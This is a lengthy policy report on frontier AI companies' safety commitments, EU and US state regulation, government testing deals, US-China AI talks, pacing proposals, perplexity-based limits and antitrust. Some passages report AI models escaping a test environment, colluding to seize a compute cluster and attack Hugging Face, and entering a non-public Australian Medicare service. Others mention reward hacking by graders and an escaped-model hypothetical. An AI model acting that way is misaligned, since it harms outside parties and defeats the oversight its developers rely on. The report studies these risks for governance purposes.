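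Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to stay in line with the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

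The argument is coherent, and arms control treaties also rest on reciprocity. But those treaties usually come with inspections or satellite monitoring, so each side can check whether the other is complying. Anthropic cannot inspect OpenAI or DeepSeek, so it may never be confident enough for its conditional promise to take effect. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen, and it gave up its earlier promise before that promise had required it to pause.

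Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they gave reasons publicly, and Anthropic gave unusually full ones. But that right covers how a company meets the commitments, and one of the commitments is to hold back a model whose risks stay above the threshold, with no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could answer that it decides what counts as an intolerable risk, and may now consider competitors' behaviour when doing so. The text does not clearly rule that out, which illustrates how little a company gives up by signing.

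OpenAI made its promises depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both kinds of halting condition.

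The old policy changed Anthropic's behaviour while the company could afford to comply. To meet it, Anthropic built better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons and switched on the stricter protections in May 2025. In April 2026, two months after rewriting the policy and dropping the pledge, it still withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, but no competitor was then selling an equivalent model. A harder test would be a situation in which holding back meant losing customers to a rival's equally dangerous product, and the companies have now mostly exempted themselves from holding back in that situation. Several have since proposed joint limits instead.

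### The European code and American state laws

Governments have begun to make parts of the Seoul commitments compulsory. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever it is based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model withdrawn from the European market.

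The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It resembles the Seoul commitments but is more specific. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also tell the authorities how they intend the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse requests.

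The table shows where nine developers stood in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed |
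| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | No public position |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No public position |

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta refused to sign but still had to comply with the act, so it would have to show compliance in some other way and could expect more questions from the Commission. The same applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. The code requires signatories with the most capable models to have a safety framework, which they give to the Commission but need not always publish, so Mistral, a signatory, may have one that outsiders cannot see.

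The EU can therefore hold American companies to rules that Washington did not write, which Britain and South Korea could not do in Seoul. The Commission can keep a model out of the EU market, but it cannot make a company supply one.

American states have also turned promises into law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still weaken its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Britain, which had organised the Seoul commitments with South Korea, planned its own law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Ministers delayed the bill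 in 2025.

### New Delhi

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading American developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI made a new set of voluntary commitments. They promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to test their models in more languages and cultural settings, particularly those of poorer countries.

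Neither promise gives a company a reason to hold back a model. The host's priorities explain much of the change. CFR described Narendra Modi's government as more worried that a few rich countries would capture AI's benefits than that the technology would become too powerful. The new promises address a weakness, since models understand many languages poorly. The companies also give up little by making them, because better performance in Hindi or Swahili attracts customers.

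### Testing agreements

Companies have also made agreements with individual governments, and the earliest concerned testing. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that access (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

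In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute signed written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the public could use them. The agreements let the testers advise the companies, but neither institute could stop a release.

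### A memorandum with Britain

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). The DeepMind memorandum offered British scientists priority access to some of the company's scientific models and included plans for an automated laboratory in Britain.

OpenAI's memorandum with the British government is typical of these agreements. OpenAI said it would explore investing in British data centres, expand its London office and share technical information about its models' abilities and security risks with the AI Security Institute. The government said it would look for uses of advanced AI in public services and business, and named justice, defence and education technology among the possible areas.

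The memorandum is voluntary, creates no legal obligations and gives OpenAI no advantage in bidding for government contracts. Neither side can enforce it, so the government could only have complained if OpenAI had never built anything in Britain. Most of the commitments use verbs such as "explore", which would make them hard to breach even if they were binding.

The memorandum gave OpenAI regular contact with officials and a government's public endorsement, which helps it sell to other governments. Britain got a channel for technical information that it could not have demanded by law. Obligations that either side could enforce in court came later, in ordinary contracts such as the Ministry of Justice's October 2025 arrangement to give about 2,500 staff access to ChatGPT.

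Britain's memorandum with Anthropic did not guarantee the government access to the company's best models, and the AI Security Institute reportedly did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's June promises to the US Commerce Department were far stronger, because the department could respond to a breach with new export controls.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering agreements of this kind through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It offers governments help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country, and support for local start-ups. In return, partner countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" in competition with authoritarian versions, and said it would coordinate with the US government. In December 2025 the company hired George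 Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the programme.

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, was announced as the first partner two weeks after the programme itself. G42 would build a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that used one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres that March showed the military risk of the location.

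OpenAI's choice of the Emirates is hard to reconcile with its talk of democratic AI, but it fits American policy. Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi a week before the announcement and agreed to a wider AI partnership with the Emirati government, which promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The American government also hoped to keep the Gulf states from relying on Chinese technology. OpenAI gained customers and computing power, and the Emirates gained priority access to American chips.

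Unlike the British memoranda, the Gulf project involves billions of dollars and commercial contracts that courts or arbitrators can enforce. It also depends on the US government, which is not a party to those contracts, because the cluster's advanced Nvidia chips need American export licences. The project waited months for these licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If Washington stopped issuing licences, OpenAI could not finish the cluster, regardless of its commitments to Abu Dhabi.

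## AI companies in US-China talks and at summits

AI companies have also tried to influence agreements between governments. American developers have talked privately with Chinese experts since 2023. In 2026 their leaders proposed international bodies, standards and limits for AI while Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were negotiating about it. Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, Track 2 only private people, and Track 1.5 both.

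### Geneva, 2023

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known for its work on Middle Eastern conflicts, convened the meetings. They stayed secret until the *Financial Times* reported them in January 2024.

The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, according to DailyAI's summary of that report. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which are among China's largest AI developers, did not attend. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

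The group discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals that might be useful to the UN Security Council and to Britain's Bletchley Park summit. One participant said that if this group agreed on standards, it would be "much easier to bring the others along". No agreement or joint statement is publicly known. China signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risks soon after the October meeting, but Britain had invited Beijing directly, and there is no evidence that the Geneva talks affected China's decision to sign.

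### Later unofficial talks

More is publicly known about other series of talks. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run Track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, mainly bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Participants proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They asked governments to set up incident reporting between national AI safety authorities when they met in Venice that September.

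Governments later adopted two ideas that had circulated in these meetings. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. People involved in the Brookings series had recommended this, but it was already American policy, and the two governments had held their own talks on AI that May. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as the scientists in Venice had urged. The unofficial talks probably gave officials ideas and a shared vocabulary, but no public evidence shows that they changed a government's decision.

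### The Logan Act

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own to try to make peace with France. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and have never won a conviction.

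An American engineer who discusses safety tests with a Tsinghua professor is very unlikely to violate the Logan Act, because the engineer is not trying to change China's position in a dispute. The *Financial Times* also reported that the White House knew about the Geneva talks. An executive who promised Chinese officials to lobby against chip controls in return for a safety pledge would face more legal risk, though a conviction would still be surprising, since there has been none in more than two centuries.

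Export controls are a more practical constraint. A detailed explanation of how to bypass a model's safeguards, or of the information it can provide about viruses, could count as controlled technology. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests that the two sides exchange methods for structuring tests but keep the prompts and the biological knowledge to themselves.

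### The Beijing summit

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led global AI governance body with China as a member. He thought the American lead in AI gave Washington an opportunity to create one (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)).

The summit's more modest result was an agreement to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called it one of the summit's three most important achievements and said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's announcement did not describe the agenda. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Singer says the Geneva meeting failed because the delegations were mismatched, with Washington sending technical experts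 to discuss extreme risks and Beijing sending foreign policy specialists who wanted the chip controls lifted.

The newsletter aisafetychina collected Chinese views of the agreement in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping deal unrealistic and recommended narrow cooperation, including a way to communicate about AI incidents, because one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Lehane's American-led body would have faced that objection from the start. A state-linked think tank cited Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that AI risks had become global.

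### Altman's forum

At the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June, Sam Altman was the first chief executive to speak. He proposed an international forum, potentially led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. Five days earlier, Washington had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters he hoped common standards would help other countries keep their access. According to Semafor, he also said countries and companies had been "coalescing" around the idea, though this is OpenAI's own account of how the leaders received its proposal.

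Lehane described a forum for "democratic countries", which would exclude China, although a month earlier he had wanted China in an American-led body. The two proposals could be compatible, with allies writing standards first and negotiating with Beijing later, but OpenAI did not publicly explain how it reconciled them.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 created the board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. Its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them, and China is a member. The comparison therefore fits Lehane's May proposal better than the one he described in June.

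### Pacing AI research

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still testing had hacked outside websites. Several OpenAI models had cooperated to escape a closed test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That month more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

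The signatories worried about AI systems doing AI research. If each model helps build a better one, abilities could improve faster than people can test them, and engineers might understand less about each new system.

The letter did not define pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a conditional version in which experts would decide which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research into safety work or new uses for existing models. It could keep serving customers, and progress might still be much faster than it is now.

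IFP found good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but mostly qualitative evidence on how dangerous this would be. It wanted governments to have more evidence than open letters and companies' private studies before acting on the larger claims. It also recommended that government and industry jointly develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing. Without these, Washington and Beijing would each have little reason to believe that the other had slowed down.

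### China's conditions

On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, set two conditions for substantive talks. Both sides would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show that its rules bound its own companies. The account accused Anthropic's Claude of covertly monitoring users. It described American proposals for controlling AI as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies" (Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)).

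Anthropic was an obvious target because it had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services and publicly accused Chinese developers of copying its models. Bloomberg had also reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos could be used as a weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that Washington had already mostly met the second condition. Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its review framework. But the framework is secret, so Beijing cannot check how strictly it applies to American companies.

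Before the talks, the United States also raised the idea that American and Chinese developers should "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters. This was the largest role for companies that either government is known to have suggested. The Center for American Progress called self-policing inadequate after the July incidents.

### Amodei's essay

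On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". About a week later, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed coordination between American developers and independent evaluators working inside them. He wrote that any slowdown should last no longer than the lead that American companies have over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

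If the American lead were nine months, for example, the companies could delay by up to nine months in total to work on safety before Chinese developers caught up. Any further delay would let those developers overtake them. Anthropic argues on this basis for keeping advanced chips from China, since a longer lead would allow a longer delay.

The plan gives American developers some time without depending on Chinese cooperation. But it gives Beijing little reason to slow down, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. Its only measure against a dangerous Chinese model is chip controls, which would delay the model.

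Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objected that a company founder should not make diplomatic recommendations for his country, especially ones that raise tension with the government it most needs to work with. Shultz also thought Amodei had implied, without evidence, that Chinese researchers were unconcerned about losing control of AI. Singer offers some support for this criticism. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Still, Shultz welcomed the embedded evaluators and credited the essay with getting Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis to talk to one another.

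### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI as part of their trade talks the weekend before Xi's September visit (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

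The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the governments then announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The difference could matter if the two sides ever have to decide which systems the arrangement covers.

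Neither government has announced any company as a member of its delegation. Bessent led the talks for the United States. The Center for American Progress had recommended a working group including AI companies, scientists and safety organisations from both countries, but neither government announced one. Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi, which would have given him contact with both leaders but no formal part in the negotiations. According to the public record, the talks covered the companies' products but did not include their staff, though either government may have consulted the companies privately.

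### Who would report an incident

Suppose a model being tested in California escapes and begins attacking a hospital network in Chengdu. The developer's engineers would probably notice first, if anyone in the United States did. They would have to tell their managers, the company would have to tell Washington, and an official would have to decide whether to warn Beijing. Chinese officials would then have to accept that the attack was an accident.

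The September agreement covers only contact between the two governments. Public statements do not identify who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

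Washington could usually use the channel only after a company reported an incident. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No general federal law requires such reports. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department in June that it would report malicious activity, but that promise binds only Anthropic. OpenAI has published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, but Shultz criticised its exceptions as convenient.

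OpenAI says that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing's first warning through official channels would have depended on OpenAI noticing the access and deciding to disclose it.

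China's reporting rules are stricter on paper. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack by its own model on someone else's network. Beijing has also not promised to pass on everything it learns.

### Shenzhen

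In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

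Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

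Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Anthropic had lost its Pentagon business partly because it wanted a contract to require human decisions in lethal attacks. That requirement would have prevented a commander from personally ordering an operation and then letting software choose every target in it, but the agreement as Bessent described it would not.

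Companies apparently had no part in this either. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders then proposed an arrangement between the companies. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits in an essay on 22 November. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence"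 than give up human control, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This goes further than the usual argument for safety testing, because it implies that a company could have to stop even if its system passed every test.

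They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a company can act faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. But OpenAI chose to pause and decided when to resume, and the essay named no outside body to verify a future pause (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)).

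### Perplexity as a yardstick

An agreed limit needs a measurement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure its perplexity, engineers run it on a text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

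perplexity = *e*^loss

If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. When it fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

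The measure is practical because it takes little compute, changes smoothly, and applies to the pretrained model, before later stages turn it into a finished product. So a company could learn that it was near a limit before it had built the most capable version. The limits would rest only partly on perplexity, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) noted.

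Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but raised several objections to the measure.

The companies' scores are not comparable, because each developer tests its models on its own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model could score better on one company's code than on another's. Only 0.23 separates GPT-3.5 from a model that solves open mathematical problems on OpenAI's scale, and differences between codebases could easily change a score by that much. A common test would fix this if an outside body kept it secret and scored models per character rather than per token, since developers divide text into tokens differently.

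Perplexity also does not measure improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained this way can learn to satisfy the grader without doing what the developer wanted.

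Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game, because a developer trying to stay under a cap would want a bad score. It could add unpredictable code to the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and do the rest of the training in a stage the rule did not cover.

The second and third objections apply to any single number, so they are reasons to combine perplexity with tests of finished models. Kaplan named evaluators working inside the companies as one way to check in his post. His first objection is the easiest to solve technically, but solving it requires rivals to let someone else test their unreleased models.

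### Antitrust law and slowing down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example, and a court could see an agreement to delay better models in much the same way. Such agreements are difficult to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

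On 18 September, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

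The suit looks weak on the public evidence. Several chief executives favour the same policy, but that does not prove they agreed to follow it, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. A company may also slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in September. But if four rivals accepted a common limit on perplexity, the subscribers could point to an actual agreement instead of having to infer one.

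The government could remove much of this risk without new legislation. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Either route would give officials a say in what the companies agree to, which OpenAI's November essay did not provide for. Bringing Chinese developers into such an agreement would be harder, legally and politically.

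### Advisers or negotiators

The best argument for involving companies is that they know things governments do not. Officials cannot write a useful definition of an incident without knowing what engineers can detect, and the companies run the tests that diplomats would want to standardise. Singer recommends that Washington work closely with developers, partly so that its negotiators do not accidentally reveal commercial or security secrets. Companies can also act quickly, as when OpenAI stopped training its models while the US and Chinese governments were still preparing a dialogue.

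The companies also have a clear commercial interest in their proposals. OpenAI hoped that its proposed standards would protect other countries' access to frontier models, which it sells, and Anthropic's plan for pacing includes restrictions on its Chinese competitors. This does not make either proposal wrong, but a negotiator who relied on either company would be getting safety advice from a business with a product to sell. There is also a risk of capture, in which officials adopt the industry's view of a problem because the industry supplies most of their information. To counter this, IFP proposes giving the government's own testing centre at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.

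Altman and Amodei also have no public mandate to decide how much of the American lead to give up for safety, and Chinese developers cannot easily contradict their government in a meeting with foreigners. An agreement between companies from the two countries would therefore mix private American preferences with Chinese state policy, and it would be hard to say on whose behalf the American side had made concessions.

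The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a workable division of labour between companies and governments. In 1989 chemical companies met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra to discuss a ban, and manufacturers helped to test inspection methods at their own plants. Governments then negotiated the treaty, signed it in 1993 and took responsibility for enforcing it. The comparison is imperfect, because few chemical companies depended on selling weapons, whereas the most capable models are frontier AI companies' main product. If Washington and Beijing take up Abiri's suggestion to discuss what developers must do before releasing a model, the companies will be advising on their own obligations, and negotiators will need independent testers most in those talks.
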